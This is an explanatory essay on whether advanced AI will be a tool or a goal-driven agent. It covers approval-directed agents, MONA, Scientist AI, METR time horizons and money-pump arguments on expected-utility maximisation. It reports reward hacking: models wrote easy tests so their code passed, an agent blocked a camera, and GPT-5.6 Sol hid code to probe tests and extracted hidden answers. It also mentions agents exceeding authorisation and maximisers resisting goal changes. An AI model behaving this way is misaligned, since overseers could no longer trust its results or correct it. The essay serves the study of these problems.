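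None of this makes agents easier to build. A self-driving car is more useful than a set of directions, but engineers had good navigation software many years before they had cars that could carry passengers without a human driver. Agents' greater usefulness explains why companies would pay for the extra work. Karnofsky had considered a version of this argument, in which developers build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He replied that the remedy would be security measures against launching unsafe agents, which doesn't address how hard agents would be to build.

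### Do agents become more capable?

The essay's second argument starts with a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose only to communicate, in which case it works as a tool. The essay adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps. But a developer still has to find a good agent, and that can be harder when there are more possible designs to search.

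A program can learn from fewer examples if it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs about 1,000 measurements to locate the melting point to within roughly a thousandth. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range every time, so ten measurements are enough. On problems like this, choosing the data can reduce the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

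On harder problems, a random data set may contain nothing useful. Random movements of a robot arm will almost never pick up a cup, so a program trained only on recordings of them has almost no successes to learn from. A program that tries its best guess and adjusts to the result can gradually work towards picking up the cup. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional strength to a superhuman level by playing against itself.

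But many of the essay's examples don't need a system that acts in the world. The essay counts a network as taking actions when the network pays more attention to one part of an image, spends longer on a difficult input or selects which stored examples to train on. Its examples also include programs that search for better network designs. A translation system can use all these methods and still only translate. The examples show that it helps to let a system control its own computation, and Karnofsky's tools can also control theirs.

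Experiments are a better test, because they require someone to act. Karnofsky answered that a tool could identify which data would be useful and why, and people could collect it. This would work well for the melting point, since a technician could take all ten measurements in an afternoon. It would have been impractical for AlphaGo, which played millions of games, but those games took place inside a computer and affected nothing outside it. The case for an agent is strongest where learning requires many real-world trials, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

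The essay also concedes that systems that make more of their own choices are harder to implement and can need far more computation to train, and it calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". It predicts that the extra effort will produce better systems in the end. The essay therefore supports the view that agents are the more capable design, but it also agrees with Karnofsky's original intuition that a simpler system is easier to get working.

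### General ability from many narrow services

Drexler accepts that AI may become able to do every task people can, but denies that this requires a general-purpose agent. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, separate systems each perform a limited task, and some of them develop new services. If a hospital wanted a program to schedule operations, one service might interpret the request and ask questions about it. Others would propose designs, train and test them, and monitor the finished program.

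Drexler's main example of a service is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It may benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency doesn't train it to use that knowledge for anything else. Drexler sees little to gain from describing such a system as an agent with a utility function over the future of the world. Its builder needs a way to judge translations, which is a much smaller problem than judging everything that might happen.

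Drexler's account of progress in AI follows from the same idea. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, and each advance speeds up the next. When he wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs and learning algorithms, though people still had to define what to search through. The research process as a whole improves, so no individual system has to rewrite itself. Engineers can also test a finished service before releasing it, because it doesn't keep changing.

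Drexler concludes that an agent able to transform itself would be "strictly more difficult to implement" than this kind of automated research. That follows if the agent has to perform all the same research tasks and also manage its own transformation. But 50 separate services aren't necessarily easier to build than one general system. Fifty services have 1,225 possible pairings, and wherever two work together, someone has to make sure one can use the other's output. Information can also get lost between them. For example, the scheduling service may not know what a surgeon told the service that interprets requests.

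Critics therefore expect integrated agents to outcompete services. One system that remembers the whole project can use what it learned in one part to improve another, and doesn't have to wait for a person to pass on the results. Drexler replies that specialisation helps in learning different skills, and that people can guide and monitor research without approving every step. He also points out that services can pool their experience. For example, the developers of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving each day, far more than one car could cover.

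Large language models have partly supported each side. A single network trained on a broad range of text can translate, summarise and write programs, so developers did not have to assemble general ability from narrow parts. But the same network can provide each of these as a bounded service, as Drexler expected of systems with broad knowledge. His model also includes agents, which other services build for particular tasks. If one service can divide up any project, assign the parts and keep working until the goal is met, the combined system may be hard to distinguish from the agent it was supposed to replace. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study.

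### Choosing actions by predicted approval

Other researchers have tried to keep a system that acts while removing its long-range goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. For each action, the agent estimates the rating that a human overseer would give it after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

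$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating of } a \text{ after long consideration}\big]$$

This formula still maximises an expected value, but it assigns that value to the action rather than its outcome, so the design needs no utility function over the world. If a delivery robot could save time by driving through a garden, an ordinary maximiser would avoid this only if its utility function included the flower beds. An approval-directed robot only needs to predict that the dispatcher would disapprove. Because the builder doesn't have to define damage in terms of the robot's world model, a change to the model doesn't cause an ontological crisis. The design can also rank every action, unlike proposals for tool-like behaviour that rely on incomplete preferences.

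An approval-directed agent also has an advantage when the builder makes a mistake. A maximiser with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since the change would make the original goal harder to achieve. An approval-directed agent would resist correction only if it predicted that the overseer would approve of resistance.

The overseer now has to supply the foresight, which is a new difficulty. A chess novice would give many of AlphaZero's best moves low ratings, so an agent directed by the novice's approval would not play them. Christiano proposes letting the overseer consult AI systems, including earlier versions of the agent, so that her judgement improves along with the agent. The developers then have to keep these systems' errors from distorting her judgement. As with any learned score, a powerful search can also exploit errors in the predicted ratings.

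Since 2022, developers have routinely used a closely related method, training chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. The ratings serve only as a training reward, so the gap between reward and result remains.

### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a system can learn to take a first step whose only benefit is that it makes cheating possible afterwards. MONA credits each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it looks useful for the future.

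In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests get an approval score of 0.5 and the code then passes 60% of the time, while easy tests get 0.3 and the code always passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to write easy tests, because their expected total reward is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, compared with 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for thorough tests. MONA would train it to write thorough tests, because it uses only the approval score to train the first step.

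The experiment came out much like this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, and its code passed them without being correct. With MONA, it did not learn this trick. The same pattern appeared in a small simulated world where an agent had to push a box into a hole, and a camera would end the task once it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could collect rewards for the others, and MONA did not. To prevent either trick, the overseer only had to refrain from rewarding the step that prepared it, and didn't have to recognise the trick itself.

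MONA leaves out the part of a maximiser that connects present actions to distant rewards. The developer then doesn't have to detect every harmful long-range plan, but the system is also kept from learning useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If AlphaZero had been trained this way with a human overseer, it would have had trouble learning strategies that no human player recognised as good. Developers must also choose the length of a step. If a step covers an hour of work, a system can learn to cheat within it, while steps of a few words require an enormous number of judgements. The overseer also has to judge each action before seeing how it turned out, because approval based on results would reintroduce the distant rewards.

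The published tests were small. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the longer task took place on a grid of squares. The tests show that the method can prevent some kinds of cheating, but not how much less capable it would make a system that works on a project for days.

### Scientist AI: predicting without pursuing a goal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

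$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, data}) = \sum_{\text{theories } t} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, t)\, P(t \mid \text{data})$$

A Scientist AI resembles AIXI without its rewards or its search over actions. Karnofsky's tool needs a utility function for every request, but a Scientist AI can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse without assigning a utility to the collapse.

Removing the utility function and the search over actions doesn't make averaging over theories easier. There are far too many theories to check, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the average. The developers then have to show that the approximation is accurate on questions unlike those in the training data, for which the right answer may be unknown. They also need the system to separate what is true from what people write, because a model that only learns to predict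 text may repeat popular mistakes.

A Scientist AI can predict which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and people can then run the experiment. But Tallinn's point about Karnofsky's tool applies here too. A short program could repeatedly query the AI for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carry it out. The designers can't prevent this by leaving goals out of the model, so they also have to control how people use it.

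One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Developers must still define harm and choose an acceptable level of risk, which is part of the problem of specifying values. The limit must also account for how often the agent acts. If the limit is one in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

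The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a report on a finished system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. The best-known AI products of 2026 come from companies that instead trained language models to act.

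## How did language models become agents?

Between 2022 and 2026, the companies behind those products turned programs that predict text into assistants that answer questions, and then into agents that carry out tasks. These years are a good test of the earlier predictions because developers could choose whichever design worked best and had strong commercial reasons to do so.

### From text predictor to agent

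A language model begins as a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) It gives a passage of n words the probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to passages people wrote. At this stage the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may write an answer or, because its training data include quizzes, more questions.

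Developers turned these models into assistants by training them on examples of helpful conversations and then on people's ratings of replies. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a tool because it wrote answers and the user decided what to do with them.

Turning an assistant into an agent takes mostly ordinary software. Suppose an online shop rejects every order from Norway, and the owner wants an agent to fix the fault. She writes a prompt that states the task in plain language and lists some tools, which are commands the model can write to read a file, search the web or run a program. The model still produces only text, but a surrounding program, called the scaffold, looks for these commands and carries them out.

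The scaffold then adds the result to the text and has the model continue. If one command opens the shop's error log, and the log shows an invalid postcode, the model's next command will probably open the code that checks postcodes, because a competent programmer would look there next. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit.

The record of a long job can exceed the amount of text that the model can take in at once, so the scaffold lets the model store notes and retrieve them later. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) describe an early system that relied heavily on such notes. Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with characters run by GPT-3.5, an ordinary chat model. Each character had a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals.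 The scaffold stored each character's observations as sentences, and the model rated their importance, picked out the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One character woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

The final step, reinforcement learning on long tasks, changes the model itself. Developers choose tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. The agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, the change to the parameters θ is proportional to

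$$\sum_{i} (R_i - \bar{R}) \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h) is the probability that the model takes action a after history h. If two attempts in eight pass, the average is 0.25. Training raises the probability of every action in a passing attempt with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of every action in a failing one with a weight of 0.25. An early action gets credit for a success that comes hundreds of steps later, which MONA prevents. The model can therefore learn to check its work or to abandon a bad approach without anyone describing these habits.

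None of these steps requires anyone to write a utility function over the world. The shop owner writes a sentence, and for each training task the developers write a check that covers only that task. The language model provides a rough substitute for each part of an explicit maximiser. It has learned a lot about what actions lead to, it can usually infer from a request what the user would object to, and it proposes a plausible action directly instead of scoring all the alternatives.

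### Measuring the pace

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

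$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task.

The table takes METR's results from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except for two figures. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from METR's January 2026 estimates, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

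| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled four times in about 13 months, from 60 minutes to 16 hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers had earlier estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and use of tools.

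An agent's horizon, the length of plan it can complete, can grow just because it makes fewer mistakes. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, cutting its error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the longest plan it can complete half the time about ten times longer. A tenfold increase in the horizon therefore doesn't require a new kind of agent, and it isn't evidence that the agent has started to calculate expected utilities.

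Reinforcement learning probably contributed to the recent faster growth in time horizons. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts this growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

### How far to trust the numbers

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change an estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 was already hard to measure because it solved some of the hardest tasks, and Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for long horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models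 fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

Two independent analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 therefore probably reflects a smaller improvement than a tenfold increase would for a later model.

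METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and its estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how the evaluators treat cheating. METR doesn't consider any value in that range reliable. Some later figures are extrapolations rather than measurements. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career charity 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models by extrapolating from an index that Anthropic calculates for its own models.

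METR has since moved towards harder and more varied tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented updated results from METR, which had added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

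### Slower progress where success is hard to check

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November results show that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

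Results from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons than the headline figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These figures would put the agents' 50% horizon at roughly two hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

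Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares this with the four hours in METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. But Naam estimates that projections based on METR's data exceed the companies' figures by more than 30 times, so familiarity with the code can't explain all of it. Real tasks are also vaguer, and METR has found that agents score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

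This pattern suggests that some of the difficulty of specifying a utility function has moved into training. Developers don't need to score every state of the world, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each practice task. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing may take months. Judgement may also be harder to learn for other reasons, so the slower progress there isn't conclusive evidence that scoring is the obstacle.

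### What became of the predictions

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's post, participants in the online discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* considered who had been right. One thought that Karnofsky had partly foreseen the boom in generative AI, but that Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as possible for the economic value. That view has become much easier to defend since then.

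Karnofsky was right that widely useful tools would come first, though not for the reason he gave. ChatGPT was a tool because developers had huge amounts of text to train on and had not yet connected the model to anything else. Unlike the tool he had sketched, it had no hand-written planner.

Tallinn's "master" program, which would query a tool and act on its answers, is close to what developers built. AutoGPT, one of the first widely known language agents, used this kind of loop in 2023. But GPT-4, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of only about four minutes, and adding a loop didn't make it reliable enough for long projects. Most of the work since then has gone into better models and training. How quickly developers turned tools into agents supports Yudkowsky's view that a general tool and a general agent need largely the same abilities. Once a model could understand a request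 and predict what would help, developers could use those abilities in either a tool or an agent.

Branwen correctly predicted that people would want agents and that reinforcement learning would help to produce them. Developers used it mainly on models that had already learned a great deal from text, which fits his doubts about the method. This history gives less support to the older assumption that a capable agent would be built around a utility function.

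One participant in the 2023 discussion made this point with a task Nate Soares used in 2017, in which a robot has to fill a cauldron. An explicit maximiser would score 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. After filling it, the robot might be 99% sure that it is full. Another bucket of water would raise this to 99.9%, and flooding the room doesn't lower its score, so the robot keeps pouring. The participant expected a robot controlled by a language model to simply fill the cauldron, and to stop if asked. If it were so hard to give a generally intelligent system an everyday goal, GPT-4 should already have been making many absurdly literal mistakes, but it mostly wasn't.

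Another participant attributed this to the model's training on human language, which teaches it that "fill the cauldron" means getting a satisfactory result, not the highest possible probability of a full cauldron. This is strong evidence that conveying a modest task is easier than it looked in 2017. It is much weaker evidence about explicit maximisers, because the language model isn't one. A third participant replied that none of this would matter if someone trained an extremely capable planner with a single simple desire. Another thought that a program with an explicit utility function would in some ways be easier to predict than ChatGPT, which might show its users only some of what it was doing.

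### Do language agents differ in kind from maximisers?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents differ from older learning systems, which acquire their goals from a mathematical objective that may be wrong. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A language agent's goal is a written sentence, such as "put the red bricks on top of the blue bricks", and the model uses common sense to work out what would count as success.

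A written goal also helps an agent distinguish means from ends. Researchers trained another system to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a world with plenty of keys, it kept collecting more than it could use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to stop once it has enough, because it can reason that keys are useful only for opening chests. People can also read an agent's goals and plans in its notes.

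The language agents they describe don't represent degrees of belief or utilities as numbers. They point out, however, that a model which rates the importance of memories could also assign probabilities and utilities. A developer could ask a model for five possible plans, the likely outcomes of each, and a probability and a score from 0 to 10 for every outcome, then use a few lines of code to calculate the expected utilities. The result would be a crude explicit maximiser, only as good as the model's estimates. Language models have therefore made maximisers easier to build as well, though a developer who can just ask for a good plan may see little reason to add the calculation.

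Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to a catastrophic loss of human control. They suggest that language agents could reduce this to 0.05%, or 1.9% on more cautious assumptions. They chose the size of these reductions themselves to illustrate their argument, which depends on the agent's written goal governing what it does.

Training on outcomes weakens that assumption. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubted that the underlying model would secretly pursue goals of its own, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent, and partly because its parameters don't change while the agent runs. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks has already acted as an agent, given a description of its tools, and the training has adjusted its parameters according to the results. The sentence in the prompt then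 competes with the habits that earned reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did foresee pressure to use reinforcement learning, since language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experiment. They suggested limiting it to separate modules for narrow tasks, but developers have applied it to the main model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests fits this objection. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The result resembles the upturned brick, even though this model received its task in plain language. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so training may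 not be the only cause.

The written plan may also leave out some of the agent's reasons. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could sway two earlier models, which then justified their answers without mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. A reader of the forum version of their article raised a related concern, asking why it didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. Christiano had thought such attacks would be hard to prevent in a similar design.

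None of this turns a language agent into an expected-utility maximiser. Rewarding a model for passing thousands of separate checks can teach it to look for whatever passes the next one, without giving it a single ranking of all outcomes. In 2026 some agents pursued their assigned tasks beyond what their developers had authorised, which shows that they pursued goals persistently but not that they had a fixed utility function. An agent can work hard to get round an obstacle in one task and then drop that goal when the next prompt sets a different one.

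## Must a capable system be an expected-utility maximiser?

Nobody designed today's language agents as expected-utility maximisers, but Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 and 2008 that capable systems will become maximisers whatever their designers intend. Yudkowsky developed the argument in later essays. An agent whose preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. These losses give the agent a reason to repair its preferences, and they give developers a reason to prefer a system without the flaw. Once no violations remain, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, though it may still run on stored habits.

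### A money pump against cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022) illustrates the loss in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the assistant post pays $1,000 more. She starts as a full professor and pays the dean $20 to become an assistant professor, then $20 to become an associate professor, and another $20 to become a full professor again. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

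An agent with cyclic preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. Omohundro described a driver whose preferences among three cities are circular, so he keeps driving from one to the next and burning fuel.

If the academic knows all the offers in advance, she can protect herself by working backwards from the last one. She knows that once she had the associate post, she would pay to get the professorship back. So she takes the assistant post and refuses the second trade, which leaves her with a job she prefers to the one she started with.

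Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that looking ahead no longer helps. The dean now makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the professorship.
2. Swap the professorship for the associate post.
3. Swap the professorship for the assistant post.

If she reached the third offer, she would accept it. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the associate post and the assistant post, and would take the associate post. At the first, she is choosing between the professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she prefers the professorship even at that price. She pays $20, although she could have kept the job for free by refusing all three offers. With enough extra rounds, the dean can make her pay more than $1 million.

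Training can also remove cycles even when nobody exploits them. If a reinforcement-learning environment scores an agent on its final results, strategies that go round in circles score badly, and training makes them less likely. Defenders of the argument think evolution did something similar to animals, which mostly act as if they had ranked desires.

### What the theorems leave out

Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, which is only one of the four axioms. To conclude that capable agents will maximise expected utility, one must also show that violating the other three leads to a similar loss. AI safety writers often cited "coherence theorems" as proof of such losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined these theorems and found that none proves this.

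The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar theorem by Leonard Savage state the conditions under which a utility function exists, but neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they apply to beliefs. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. This gives her a reason to fix her probabilities, but it doesn't limit what she may prefer.

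The complete class theorem comes closer to showing that a capable system must maximise expected utility. It shows that a strategy is needlessly worse than some alternative unless it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro's original derivation also overlooked completeness.

Some readers objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. On a looser definition, a theorem only has to link some way of avoiding foolish losses to some kind of consistency. This is a reasonable complaint about Thornley's title, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to lose anything.

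The answer affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all require completeness, although his argument against cycles doesn't. He calls his argument for continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument, because the exploiter has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up in return for the payment.

### Having no preference between two things

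An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two options. It can lack a preference between them in two ways, which Thornley distinguishes by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case, which completeness rules out, a preferential gap.

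No utility function can represent the gap. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have to have a higher utility than the album.

Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg. It would have lost a dollar through two trades it had no objection to.

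Unlike the academic, this agent can refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore gives it a rule never to choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose an option it likes less than another available one, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If Z were worse than Y, then by transitivity it would also be worse than X, and an agent that planned ahead would never have turned down X to be left with two worse options.

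*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends this result to situations that involve chance. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and never follows one that is worse than another acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences don't need to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better than the next.

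### Should past options matter?

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational, using a money pump that an agent can't escape just by planning ahead. Suppose the owner of the egg receives up to four offers, which again stop when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

She has no preference between the egg and the album, and a few dollars either way don't change that. So she might accept the fourth offer and pay $1 for an album she could have had for free. She would accept the third offer, because taking the album then avoids that risk and refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second, she is choosing between losing $2 and getting the album, and she might do either. At the first, refusing could cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers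 to keeping the egg for $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Thornley's rule breaks this chain at the last step. At the fourth offer, the owner remembers that she turned down the free album, so she won't pay $1 for it. She can therefore safely refuse every offer.

Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required this rule, but he denies that it does. The free album is no longer available by the fourth offer, so he thinks it should affect the decision no more than money already spent. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Settling the dispute over completeness requires deciding whether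 to accept this principle.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle makes agents ignore their own past choices. An agent can also do better on average by sticking to an earlier plan. Suppose someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1 million, but only if he correctly predicts that it would have paid on tails. An agent that reliably pays gains $499,975 on average, while one that reconsiders after seeing tails and refuses to pay gains nothing.

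Gustafsson's objection to proposals of this kind is that it is irrational to act against your preferences at the moment of choice. This objection doesn't work against Thornley's rule, which forbids an option only when the agent doesn't prefer it.

An engineer also doesn't need to settle what rationality requires. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about rational agents, whereas the AI argument is a prediction about advanced systems. A program can keep a list of the options it has declined and check new offers against it. If this prevents the losses, neither the program nor its developers have a reason to remove the gaps in its preferences, even if a philosopher considers those gaps irrational.

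The rule depends on that record. If the agent passes a half-finished negotiation to a copy of itself without the record, the copy may accept the trade that completes the loss. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming can also be unlucky, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

### Committees with vetoes

In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. Nobody can exploit it, because it never trades one for the other, but no utility function over pizza toppings describes its behaviour. He suggested thinking of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that makes a trade only if no member vetoes it.

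Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to needless losses. The problem is easiest to see when the members don't know which trade they will be offered. Suppose that one trade would give the first member 10 points and cost the second 1 point, and another would do the reverse. Each is equally likely to come up. If both members use their vetoes, neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade arrives, each expects to gain

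$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$$

The members have in effect agreed to add their scores and accept any trade that raises the total. An agent that applied this agreement to every choice would have complete preferences.

Petersen's agent would also accept both trades, because it compares whole plans and both members prefer this plan to refusing. This raises the worry, which Petersen calls "trammelling", that over many decisions the agent might come to act just like one with complete preferences.

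Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water. Its behaviour looks like a preference only because we are watching after it has picked a plan. Petersen also proves that none of an agent's preference gaps close unless it discovers options it had not known about. When it does, the number of options it can't rank against one another limits how far the gaps can close.

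A commenter on Petersen's article replied that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles its later choices when it picks its first plan. This doesn't make the agent exploitable, but it could matter a great deal to a designer who wants the agent to have no preference about some later event, such as being switched off, since the first plan may already favour one outcome.

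Another objection is that a designer who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences could probably build an equally capable one with complete preferences. The second agent might also be simpler, since it wouldn't need to remember which options it had turned down. This suggests that complete preferences are possible, and perhaps convenient, but not that pressure will force every agent to have them.

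### How strong is the pressure?

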